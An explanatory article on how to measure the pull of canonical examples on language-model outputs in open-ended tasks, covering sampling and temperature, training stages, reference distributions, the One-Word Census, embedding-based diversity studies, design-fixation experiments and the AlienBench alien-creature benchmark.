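# Measuring how strongly famous examples pull on language model outputs in open-ended tasks

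## What does it mean for a famous example to pull on a model's output?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which word comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People use them to look things up and also to invent things, such as a plot for a story, a name for a shop, or a hypothesis to test. These inventions often resemble something that already exists.

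Suppose a user types "invent a new board game" and receives the rules of a game called Starline. Two players take turns placing stones on a 10×10 grid, and the first to line up five wins. Once per game, each player may remove one of the opponent's stones. Apart from the name and that last rule, Starline is gomoku, also known as five in a row.

This one reply isn't enough to tell whether the model leans toward familiar games, because the resemblance might be luck, and human inventors borrow too. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* attributes part of the neglect of this problem to tests that grade each output alone. A model that sent Starline to every user could score well on every copy. Measuring the tendency takes many replies and something to compare them with, and it helps to know first how a model produces a reply.

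### Probabilities, sampling and temperature

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. (Strictly, it does this for tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) In a toy example with a four-word vocabulary, the probabilities for the word after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for *all*, 0.33 for *the*, 0.15 for *your* and 0.08 for *that*. The program generates text by sampling, which means it draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and draws again. The same request can therefore produce different replies. Early words also affect later ones. Once a reply contains "players take turns placing stones on a grid", a rule about lining up stones becomes a more likely continuation than a rule about bluffing.

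A setting called temperature controls how evenly the draw spreads over the words. The network first gives each word a raw score. The program divides every score by the temperature, τ, and only then converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of a word = exp(score / τ) ÷ the sum of exp(score / τ) over all words

*Large Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, calculates this for the four words. At τ = 1, the probability of *all* stays at 0.44. It rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1, while at τ = 10 the four words are nearly equally likely. As τ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word. A high temperature makes less likely words come up more often, including those that make no sense, but no temperature changes which words are more probable than others.

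### What each stage of training changes

The probabilities come from training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into four stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word across billions of words of web text, and when it is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the network to make the correct word more probable. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early base model responded with a request to explain gravity to a six-year-old.

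Supervised fine-tuning then trains the base model on instructions paired with suitable responses. If each instruction has only one target response, a model that fit the data perfectly would give that response a probability of 1 and every other response 0. Fine-tuning can therefore narrow a model's outputs even when the examples are good.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses, one of which a human or another model has marked as better. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the formula for the result that the standard methods aim at. For two possible replies A and B to the same request, it implies:

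odds of A over B after training = odds before × exp(β × (reward of A − reward of B))

Reward is a number that stands for how much raters like a reply, and β is larger when training ties the model less tightly to its starting point. In an invented example, two board games were equally likely before this stage, and the more familiar one gets 0.1 more reward. When the model returns one of the two, it picks the familiar game 73% of the time with β = 10 and 99% of the time with β = 50. If raters like both games equally, the odds stay where earlier training left them. So this stage can preserve a lean toward five in a row, or greatly increase it, even if no rater had a strong preference.

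In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model earns reward for responses that pass a program's checks, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or an essay that contains the required keywords. These checks do not measure whether a board game is new, so this stage can affect how the model responds to a request for a new board game only through what it learns on other tasks.

Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, argue that training almost necessarily leads to conventional output, because pretraining rewards frequent continuations and preference training rewards mass appeal. The argument is plausible, but it does not establish how strongly any given model favors conventional output, and a crude version, that models simply echo common words, fails. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, put 96 requests such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, usually eight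 times each, and asked for one-word replies. The leading answer was the one that occurs most often in general text in only 14 of the 96 categories. Carrot made up 92% of the vegetable answers and potato under 1%, although *potato* is more common in text. However, Klinge and colleagues are referring to frequency in context, which this test does not measure.

### Famous, frequent and copied

Talk of models "falling back on the familiar" runs together three different things.

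A canonical exemplar is a category member that evidence from outside the model shows to be famous among people. Psychologists have collected such evidence for decades as category norms, which record how often people name each member of a category. The most widely used set, according to *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing*, dates from 1969, when Battig and Montague had 442 US students name members of 56 categories.

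A default answer is the answer a model gives most often to a prompt, whether or not that answer is famous. It depends on the prompt as much as on the model. When asked for a painter, the models in Parikh's study most often named Picasso if limited to one word and van Gogh if given no length limit.

A memorised text is a passage of training data that a model reproduces word for word.

Suppose one model gives 1,000 replies to the board-game request, and none of them resembles chess. Chess is still a canonical exemplar because people know it well, but for this model it is neither a default nor a memorised text. Four hundred of the replies describe a game in which beekeepers trade honey across a map of hexagons. That game is only a default, because nobody has heard of it and no training document contains it. One reply repeats, word for word, the rules that a hobbyist once posted on a little-read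 web page. Those rules are memorised text, but the game is not a canonical exemplar, because almost nobody knows it, or a default, because the model almost never returns it.

In real models too, the default answer can differ from the most famous example. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) compares, in Italian, the category members that people name most readily with those that models produce. The highest overlap in the top five was only 24%, partly because some models named things outside the category. In Parikh's census, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered *gouda* in all eight runs when asked for a cheese. Some defaults are not famous at all. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) reports that a lighthouse keeper named Elias is very common in model-written stories but rare in published fiction.

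### Pull as a comparison

Pull is the degree to which outputs match canonical exemplars more than a stated reference would. In its simplest form:

pull = share of the model's outputs on the list − share of the reference's outputs on the list

The researcher fixes the list of canonical exemplars in advance. The reference distribution is the spread of answers to which the researcher compares the model's answers, such as people's answers to the same request.

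The first term means little without the second. Parikh compared the models' pooled answers with the first answers that people gave in a 2004 update of the American norms. Four of the answers show how much the result of the subtraction can vary.

| Category | Answer | Models | People | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | oak | 95% | 31% | +64 |
| Occupation | doctor | 32% | 33% | −1 |
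| Fruit | orange | 0.4% | 14% | −14 |
| Country | United States | 0.2% | 66% | −66 |

*Oak* exerts a strong pull. People answer *doctor* as often as the models do, though the models' 32% might suggest a stereotype if seen alone. *Orange* is famous but almost absent from the models' answers. The respondents' 66% in the country row reflects where they lived at least as much as what is famous, because they were American students naming their own country. Students in Brazil would have produced a different figure.

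Parikh acknowledges that the comparison is loose in other ways. People listed as many members as they could, and only the first counted, whereas each model gave a single word. Wording also matters. Models answered *diamond* 30% of the time when told "Name a gemstone", but 88% of the time when a rerun on 44 of them used the phrase in the norms, "a precious stone". If people get one wording and models the other, a difference in their answers may reflect the wording.

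A model's answers can also be compared with word frequency in general text instead of with people's answers. Parikh calculated that answers drawn in proportion to word frequency would give the leading answer an average share of 12%, against the 63% observed. Another possible reference is the pooled answers of other models, which are easy to collect and show whether one model differs from the rest. However, this comparison hides whatever the models have in common. If the other models answer *oak* 95% of the time, a model that always answers *oak* shows a pull of five percentage points.

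A rough human reference exists for the board-game request. Collins, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process*, analysed games by 484 people, each of whom invented one after rating 11 two-player grid games. Nineteen proposed five in a row on a 10×10 board, which is Starline without the twist. Ten proposed plain tic-tac-toe, a game they had rated minutes earlier. So if 30 of 100 model replies were five in a row on that board, the human rate to subtract from the model's 30% would be about 4%, but only if the model had also seen 11 grid games and had to invent another. This condition matters because the examples affected what people made. About 18% of people who had seen a game in which a player moves twice in one turn built multiple moves into their own game, compared with about 3% of those who had not.

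The list of typical games needs as much care as the reference. Suppose a researcher samples the 1,000 replies above, notices the 400 games about beekeepers, adds "beekeeping game" to the list and reports that 40% of outputs match a typical game. This reasoning is circular because any answer the model repeated would have been added to the list, so the result shows only that the model has a default. A subtler form of the same mistake is to read each output and then search for a precedent. So many board games exist that a determined search will find a relative of almost any output. The researcher has to settle the list, and the rule for what counts as a match, before looking at the outputs. For example, it is defensible to count Starline as five in a row despite its extra rule, or not to, as long as the researcher decides beforehand.

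### Same answer, same features, same wording

Whether Starline matches a familiar example depends on the level of comparison. Two outputs match at the level of the answer if they are the same thing, such as *oak* and *oak*, or five in a row under two names. At a lower level, an output can share features with a familiar example without being the same thing, as when a new game keeps the square board and the lines of stones but changes the goal. An output can also share wording with the example, even whole sentences of a published rulebook.

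Each level needs its own reference. About 92% of the games in the study by Collins and colleagues used square boards, so a square board in a model's game is weak evidence that a famous example influenced it. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) applies the same reasoning to meaning. Its score for closeness to the pretraining text is calibrated against human writing. SmolLM, a small open model, scored about 1 when it continued a given text, about the same as human writing.

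How familiar an output is in its wording is a poor guide to how familiar it is in its meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared a base model, Olmo 3, with a version that further training had turned into a reasoning model. On story prompts, their measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) reports a way of generating text that roughly doubled the novelty of four-word sequences relative to the training data, but showed no detectable difference from ordinary sampling in tests at the level of ideas. Repeated wording also need not be copied. According to *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), the Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush", but that count doesn't show whether a famous poem influenced the phrase.

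Researchers have three main ways to study this. Repeated sampling, which means giving a model the same request many times, can show how often each answer recurs but not where it came from. Text matching searches the training data for word sequences from the output, so it finds copied wording but misses an old idea expressed in new words. Influence functions estimate how an output would change if a particular training document had carried less weight, so they can identify a source that shares no wording with the output, but the estimate is approximate.

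## How can repeated sampling measure the pull?

The most direct way to find out what a model tends to answer is to give it the same prompt many times and count:

1. Fix the exact wording of the prompt and the model's settings.
2. Collect many answers, each in a fresh conversation, so that no answer can influence the next.
3. Apply a rule, chosen in advance, for which answers count as the same.
4. Count how often each answer occurs.
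5. Compare the counts with a reference distribution, such as people's answers to the same prompt.

Deciding what counts as the same is easy for single words and hard for stories. Finding a good reference is hard for both.

### From counts to numbers

Suppose 100 replies to "invent a new board game" contain 60 versions of five in a row, 20 games about surrounding territory, 10 races across the board, and 10 games that occur once each. In the formulas below, n is the number of replies, and the share of each kind of game is its count divided by n.

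| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Modal share | largest count ÷ n | 0.60 |
| Collision probability | sum of count × (count − 1), ÷ (n × (n − 1)) | 0.405 |
| Entropy | −(sum of share × log₂ share) | 1.90 bits |
| Effective number of answers | 2 to the power of the entropy | 3.7 |

The collision probability is the chance that two users who each ask once would get the same game, here about 40%. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next reply is. The effective number converts entropy into a number of equally likely games, so these replies are as varied as if the model chose evenly among 3.7 games. The modal share depends only on how often the top answer appears. If the 40 other replies were 40 different games, the modal share would still be 0.60, but the effective number would rise to 8.6.

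Sampling error limits how much 100 replies can show. The Wilson interval, a standard range for an estimated proportion p, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

If a model gives the same example in 60 out of 100 samples, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for how often it gives that example runs from about 0.50 to 0.69. For 5 out of 8 samples, the interval runs from 0.31 to 0.86, so eight samples can show that a model has a favourite but give only a very rough estimate of how strong that preference is.

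An answer that never appears in the replies may still be possible. If its probability is p, the chance of missing it in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if none of 100 replies is chess, chess could still make up about 3% of the model's output. After 1,000 replies without chess, the limit is about 0.3%. The 3/n approximation is less accurate for very small samples. For eight replies, it gives 37.5%, while the exact limit is 31%.

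The pull is the modal share minus the human rate, which was about 4% in the experiment by Collins and colleagues. This gives a pull of about 56 percentage points, plus or minus ten for sampling error in the model's share. The comparison assumes that all 60 versions used a 10×10 board and that the model was given the same example games as the people.

When the reference is other models, leave-one-out surprisal gives each model a single score. The researcher pools the answers of all the other models and computes, for each answer *a* from the model under study:

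surprisal of *a* = −log₂((times the others gave *a* + 1) ÷ (N + V))

N is the number of answers in the pool, and V is the number of different answers, including the model's own. The added 1 keeps the surprisal finite when no other model gave the answer. With invented numbers, if 790 of 832 pooled answers are *oak* and there are 15 different trees, *oak* scores 0.1 bits and a tree that no other model named scores 9.7 bits. The model's score is the average over all its answers, and each extra bit means that its answers are half as likely among the other models. A low score shows that a model tends to give the same answers as other models, but not that those answers are famous among people.

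### The One-Word Census

Parikh's census applies this procedure to 105 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1. In the October 2026 version, 95 of the 96 prompts name a category and the other is "Pick a word." A program converts each reply to lower case, strips the punctuation, keeps the last word and merges plurals and spelling variants. Two answers then count as the same only if they match exactly, so comparing the 78,348 usable answers requires no similarity score or judge.

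In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the pool. *Sahara* made up 99% of the answers for deserts, *quartz* 98% for minerals and *hammer* 95% for tools. In the median category, the top answer made up 58%. Agreement was weakest for virtues, where the top answer, *honesty*, made up 23%.

"Pick a word" is the most surprising case, because any English word would do. *Serendipity* made up 372 of 816 answers, or 46%. *Apple* came second with 44, and the answers included only 122 different words. *Serendipity* is a default, but it is hard to call it a canonical exemplar, since no survey shows that people think of it first when asked for a word.

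The one-word limit could have created some of this agreement, so Parikh repeated the category prompts without it and counted the first answer each reply committed to. *Oak* hardly changed, at 95% against 94%, while *rose* fell from 93% to 85%. Names of people, such as Picasso and van Gogh, were the exception.

These shares pool answers across models, and eight identical replies from one model give little more information than one. A Wilson interval that treated all 840 answers as independent would therefore be too narrow. Parikh resampled whole models instead. Obscure models do not explain the agreement, because the average modal share was higher among the 87 models from major labs (0.64, with a 90% interval of 0.63 to 0.66) than among the other 18 (0.56, 0.53 to 0.61), which are small, search-based or tuned to play a persona.

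The surprisal scores run from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Thirty-two percent of Phi-4's answers were given by no other model. Some of these were valid and unusual, such as *pectolite* for a mineral, and others were wrong, such as *barometer* for a type of weather, so a high score can reflect either originality or error.

When models did not give the most common answer, they usually gave the second most common one. *Tesla* made up 95% of the inventors other than *Edison*, *mustard* 91% of the condiments other than *ketchup*, and *mango* 77% of the fruits other than *apple*. In the board-game example, by comparison, the second most common game makes up only half of the replies other than five in a row. The modal share does not measure this concentration, so the runner-up's share of the remaining answers is also worth reporting.

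### Are people any more varied?

For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with the first answers that people gave in the American norms. The top answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, compared with 36% of people's, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories.

The comparison has other weaknesses besides the differences in task and wording. The 20 categories favour strong prototypes, since the models' median falls to 58% over all 96. For six categories, the model figures come from a rerun on 44 models that used the wording of the norms. And each model counts eight times but each person only once. Parikh removed this last difference by giving each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The gap remained, with the top answer taking 75% of the models' votes and 34% of people's.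 The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. A broader group than these American students would probably have given even more varied answers.

These figures show that models agree with one another more than people agree with one another. They are weaker evidence of a pull toward what people find most familiar, because models and people shared a top answer in only 5 of the 14 categories. Still, the models' choices were rarely strange, since 92% of their votes went to an answer that at least one person had given.

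The results also depend on whether a model is compared with one person or a crowd. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) point out in *NoveltyBench* that one person asked repeatedly for the best car would probably keep naming the same car, while a crowd would name many. Fifty samples from one model therefore look narrow compared with answers from fifty people, but perhaps normal compared with the answers of one person asked fifty times. The crowd is the more useful reference for a product whose answers reach millions of people.

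### When answers are longer than a word

Exact matching fails for metaphors and stories because two replies can express the same idea in different words. Researchers often compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated.

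Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used this method on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. They drew 50 replies per request from each model and reported results for 25 models in the main paper. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to a request was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Sometimes different models gave identical replies. For example, two Qwen models asked for a motto for a self-help page both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

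Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the baseline. Randomly paired replies in the study scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but such a pair might be a blurb for a new religion and an essay on oxygen. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible replies to the same request would score higher than this, because they share a topic, a language and usually a tone. Their stricter baseline is the similarity between replies to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

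They measured it on replies that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. When they clustered the replies by embedding, 32% of pairs from different clusters had a similarity above 0.8. When Claude Fable 5 labelled the idea in each reply instead, 20% of pairs with different ideas were above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs from the same request passed that threshold, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Pairs from the same request therefore pass it two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, a much smaller excess than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

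The pairs in the stricter reference also come from models, so they include any style that models share. Measuring how much that shared style contributes would require human replies to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three prompts, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that most were AI-generated.

The best-known example in the original study is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the replies in two dimensions and saw two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 read 2,150 of those replies and record what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of them and weaving in about 3%. These counts undermine the claim of two clusters, but they make the replies look even more concentrated on one famous metaphor. The river is among the oldest human metaphors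 for time, so people might favour it too. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so it is a poor guide to metaphors in general.

In the 750 replies they collected from 15 newer models, the effective number of metaphors depended heavily on the counting rule, because some replies offered several metaphors. The effective number was 6.2 when every metaphor counted, but 1.9 across only the 617 replies that gave a single metaphor. Both figures are valid, but a researcher who compared a model that lists several metaphors with one that gives a single metaphor would mistake a difference in format for a difference in imagination.

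A trained judge can replace the similarity threshold. Zhang and colleagues count two replies as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new names counts as the same story. They labelled 1,000 pairs of replies by this rule and trained a small model to reproduce the labels. To score a chatbot, they draw ten replies to a prompt, sort them into groups one at a time, and count the groups. The judge compares each reply with a randomly chosen member of each existing group in turn. The reply joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none does.

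Averaged over 1,100 prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.8, GPT-4o scored 2.9, and the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B scored 6.7. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer models seem to show the same pattern. Across the 15 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, replies from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, close to what Jiang and colleagues had reported.

The eight researchers also answered 100 of the prompts themselves. When asked for the best car of 2023, they each named a different car, while all five GPT-4o replies that they print recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Eight colleagues at one institution are a narrow sample, so this comparison probably underestimates human variety.

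The judge is a weak point. It agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs according to the main text, but 71% according to the appendix. By a rough calculation, a judge that was wrong on 21% of pairs, independently and in both directions, would sort ten equivalent replies into about two groups on average, and ten entirely different replies into between five and six. Real errors can't follow this pattern exactly, because some published scores lie outside that range. Still, a difference between scores of 1.8 and 6.7 is much safer to interpret than one between 1.8 and 2.3.

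Two other studies obtain a human reference by giving people and models the same task. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) gave 22 models and 102 people standard creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for a fork. The tests produce short lists, so differences in prose style matter less, and the statistical comparisons used only one model per developer. The models' answers were still much more alike than people's. To guard against participants who had used a chatbot, the researchers removed 12 suspected bots and prepared a second comparison with answers that earlier studies had collected in person, before chatbots were widely used.

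Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured how much of the range of human answers models cover. They split human answers into two equal groups and used the second as a benchmark for the models. An answer in the first group counted as covered if an answer from the model or the second group lay close enough to it in embedding space. For unusual uses of an object, the second group covered 89% of the first, while five open models, given the same number of answers, covered 50% on average at a temperature of 1.0. The gap was largest for answers far from the centre of the human range. This design avoids the objection to the 0.8 threshold, because the same distance cutoff applies to people and models. The models still covered less than people did when Yang and colleagues tried narrower and wider distances.

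### What can distort the estimate

**Temperature.** Yang and colleagues could set the temperature because they ran their models themselves. At 0.3, average coverage on the same task was only 21%. Researchers who use a company's hosted model depend on the provider to apply the setting. When Parikh repeated the census at a requested temperature of 0, the variety of answers fell for 58 of the 105 models, but not for the other 47, which included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. Some of these may have had little variety to lose. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, averaged about 1.2 different answers in eight runs at the original setting.

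Where setting the temperature to 0 worked, it changed the ranking. WizardLM-2 was the fifth most unusual model in the main census, with 3.04 bits, but the least unusual at temperature 0, with 0.94 bits. Its most probable answers were ordinary, and it scored high in the main census only because of wide sampling.

Many models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Parikh compared 25 models with this mode on, which is the providers' default, and with it off. Average surprisal was 1.54 bits with reasoning and 2.10 bits without, and 22 of the 25 models gave more conventional answers with reasoning on. A provider can therefore change a model's score by changing a default setting, without any new training.

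**Output format.** Software often asks a model to reply in JSON, a format that puts each piece of data in a labelled field. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) reran 31 census prompts with that request, using four samples per model. The share of *serendipity* rose from 41% to 64%, and average surprisal over all the prompts fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Asking for XML, another data format, had a similar effect. Asking for YAML or CSV had no reliable effect overall, and asking for the answer in square brackets made answers slightly more varied. Parikh suspects the difference arises because models are trained to use software tools, which often involves JSON and XML, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

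The output format can also change the default answer. In 20 samples per format, Claude Fable 5 never named *cerulean* as a colour in ordinary chat but named it every time in JSON. A test that collects answers in JSON for easier processing may therefore measure a default that chat users never see.

This experiment also shows that a model's leave-one-out surprisal can rise because other models' answers change. Llama 4 Maverick's score rose by 0.56 bits under JSON, although its own answers changed less than those of most models. The other models' answers had become more similar to each other and less similar to Maverick's, so the higher score does not mean that Maverick became more original.

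Schaeffer and colleagues added a line to the prompt telling models to act as a poet known for startling imagery. A measure of how many directions the replies' embeddings spread in rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas, based on labels from a language model, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Many replies were hard to label, so the count may have missed new ideas, but the embedding measure alone would have suggested a much larger gain in variety.

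Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, compared the effect of wording with ordinary variation from one run to the next. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 samples of each combination. An automated scorer rated the originality of every idea. They then divided the variation in the results among its sources:

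| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Choice of prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs of the same model and prompt | 11% | 34% |

Some of these shares depend on the study's design. The ten prompts ranged from a version with typing errors to "You are the most creative person on the planet". Minor rewordings scored about the same as the baseline, so the stronger instructions account for most of the 36%. Replies contained nearly 50 ideas on average, and the originality score was an average over all the ideas in a reply, so it varied less between runs than scores for single ideas would. The study covers one object, and every prompt asked for JSON.

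Haase and colleagues recommend at least 50 samples to capture how widely a model's output varies and to catch its rare exceptional replies. But taking more samples of one prompt doesn't reduce the error that comes from variation between prompts. Based on their figures for originality, spreading 100 samples over ten prompts would cut the variance of a model's estimated average to about a tenth of what 100 samples of a single prompt would give, provided the ten prompts are typical of how people might ask.

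## How can one measure closeness to familiar examples when no answer repeats?

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times to invent a creature from another planet and gets 100 creatures with different names, colours and habits. No answer repeats, so the modal share is 0.01 and the collision probability is zero. These values would indicate perfect variety even if all 100 creatures had a head, two eyes and four legs.

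To detect this, the researcher has to compare features instead of whole creatures, and list the features and the familiar form of each in advance, such as legs for movement. The pull on each feature can then be calculated as the share of the model's creatures that have the familiar form minus the share of people's creatures that have it.

### Why imaginary animals look like real ones

The method comes from a psychology experiment, the structured imagination task, which Thomas Ward introduced in a 1994 paper. Participants imagine an animal that lives on another planet. *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (Smith, Ward and Schumacher, 1993) describes an early result in which the animals tended to be symmetrical and to have sense organs and limbs, even when Ward told participants to use their wildest imagination and not to worry about whether others would find the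 animal believable. According to *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026), which adapts the task to language models, professional science-fiction writers also mostly kept the typical features of Earth animals.

Ward attributed this to people reusing what they know about animals they have already seen. Many start from one species, and the participants who said they had done so produced less innovative creatures than the rest. These species are mostly the ones that come to mind first when people list animals, so canonical exemplars pull on human invention as well. Humans are an exception, because people rarely list them as animals but often base aliens on them. A researcher who took the canonical exemplars straight from category norms would therefore miss an important one.

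Ward and Sifonis (1997), in *Task Demands and Generative Thinking*, tested whether instructions could stop people from basing imagined creatures on Earth animals. One group got no special instructions, and a second was told to make creatures as wildly different from Earth animals as they could. Both groups were equally likely to produce symmetrical creatures with standard senses and limbs. The instruction mainly changed the number of eyes, legs and so on. A third group could describe anything that might live on another planet, animal or not. This group abandoned standard senses and limbs more often, but 75% still kept both.

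So the score depends on what counts as a change. The second group's creatures still saw with eyes and walked on legs, but a score that gave credit for a fifth eye would have made them look much more original than the first group's.

### Examples seen a moment earlier

Ward's participants chose their own starting points, so we can't tell whether the starting point caused the resemblance. Less inventive people may be more likely both to think of a dog and to draw something like one. An experiment can separate these possibilities by showing examples to only some people.

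In 1991, Jansson and Smith gave engineering students and professional designers tasks that included designing a spill-proof disposable cup and a measuring cup for blind people. As Smith and colleagues summarise the results, designers who saw an example repeated its features more often than those who saw none, including unsuitable features and even ones the instructions had told them not to use. The example measuring cup had no overflow device, and designers who had seen it tended to leave one out too. This is called design fixation. *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* (Howard, 2013) describes fixation as a mental block that stops people thinking beyond what they have already seen.

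However, a designer might repeat a feature because it works, or because the example looks like a hint about what the experimenter wants. Smith and colleagues dealt with the first possibility by asking for toys and imaginary creatures, which do not have to solve a practical problem. In their first experiment, 94 students had 20 minutes to draw as many new creatures as they could for a planet just like Earth. About half of them first spent 90 seconds looking at three example creatures, all of which had four legs, two antennae and a tail. The researchers calculated how often each of these features appeared in the students' creatures. Averaged across the three features, the share was 24% for students who had seen the examples and 11% for those who had not.

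That is a pull of 13 percentage points. The reference distribution is almost ideal because the two groups did the same task and differed only in whether they saw the examples. Both groups drew about three creatures each, so the examples changed the content of the drawings but not their number. In a second experiment, a 23-minute gap between seeing the examples and drawing did not significantly weaken the effect.

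The third experiment tested whether students were copying because they thought they should. It had four groups of 20. One group heard that such examples restrict creativity and that their own ideas should be as different from the examples as possible. Another heard that ideas like the examples would be preferable.

| Group | Antennae | Tail | Four legs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 20% | 16% | 13% | 16% |
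| Examples, no further instruction | 21% | 34% | 20% | 25% |
| Examples, told to differ | 23% | 53% | 22% | 33% |
| Examples, told to be similar | 31% | 62% | 39% | 44% |

If students had copied only to please the experimenter, the instruction to differ should have stopped them. Instead, the average rose from 25% to 33%. Nearly all of the rise comes from tails and the groups are small, so this doesn't show that the instruction backfired. By a rough calculation, the data fit anything from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 20, which makes a large fall unlikely. Later studies of warnings against fixation have had mixed results.

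### AlienBench

Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen gave ten models six prompts each and sampled 30 replies per prompt at a temperature of 1.0, producing 1,800 descriptions of alien creatures. Three more models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) then judged ten features of every description. A feature scores 0 if it is typical of Earth animals and 1 if it differs in kind. It also scores 0 if it differs only in number or appearance, or if the description leaves it out. A creature's score is the sum of its feature scores, from 0 to 10, averaged over the three judges.

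An invented example shows where the boundary lies under these rules. Suppose a reply describes the skerrin, which lives in shallow caves. It has four eyes on its head and blue scales on its body. It walks on six legs, three on each side, and eats moss from the cave walls. Skerrins communicate mainly by scent and reproduce by scattering spores.

| Feature | Typical of Earth | Examples of a departure | The skerrin | Score |
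|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Left mirrors right | Radial, asymmetric | Three legs on each side | 0 |
| Senses | Eyes, ears and nose on a head | Sensing spread over the body | Four eyes on its head | 0 |
| Movement | Legs | Rolling, jet propulsion | Six legs | 0 |
| Body plan | Head, torso and limbs | No head, a colony | Head, torso and legs | 0 |
| Covering | Skin, fur, scales or feathers | Crystal, gas | Blue scales | 0 |
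| Reproduction | Two sexes | Budding, spores | Spores | 1 |
| Metabolism | Eats organic matter, uses oxygen | Feeds on radiation | Eats moss | 0 |
| Communication | Sound or visible signals | Chemical signals | Scent | 1 |
| Habitat | Land surface or open water | Permanently airborne | Shallow caves | 0 |
| Cognition | Central nervous system | Hive mind | Not described | 0 |

The skerrin scores 2, close to the human average of 1.93 (95% interval 1.57 to 2.31). That average comes from 100 people who took part through an online platform and answered only the plain prompt: "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet. Describe it in detail."

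The models' scores depended heavily on the prompt:

| Prompt | Lowest model | Average of ten models | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.16 | 4.1 | 6.88 |
| Full detail about its biology | 2.16 | 5.1 | 7.27 |
| Planet with no light | 2.37 | 4.0 | 7.11 |
| Oceans of liquid ammonia | 3.67 | 5.2 | 5.94 |
| Ten times Earth's gravity | 0.34 | 2.2 | 4.18 |
| As different from Earth creatures as possible | 8.68 | 9.3 | 9.87 |

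Under the plain prompt, every model scored higher than people did. The total pull across all ten features equals the human score minus the model's score, so it is negative for every model, from −0.23 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to −4.95 for Ministral 3, a small open model from Mistral. Luna's difference is small enough to be chance. Taken at face value, the other models' totals show that Earth animals constrain models less than they constrain people.

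The prompt made a bigger difference. When it asked for a creature "as different from any Earth creature as possible", even the lowest model scored 8.68, and Luna went from 2.16 to 8.82. So Luna can describe stranger creatures than its low score under the plain prompt suggests. When Ward and Sifonis gave people a similar instruction, the creatures people invented kept the standard senses and limbs, which suggests that this kind of instruction changes models' inventions more than people's. No one has tested this directly, though. The two studies coded features differently, and the human participants in AlienBench never saw this prompt.

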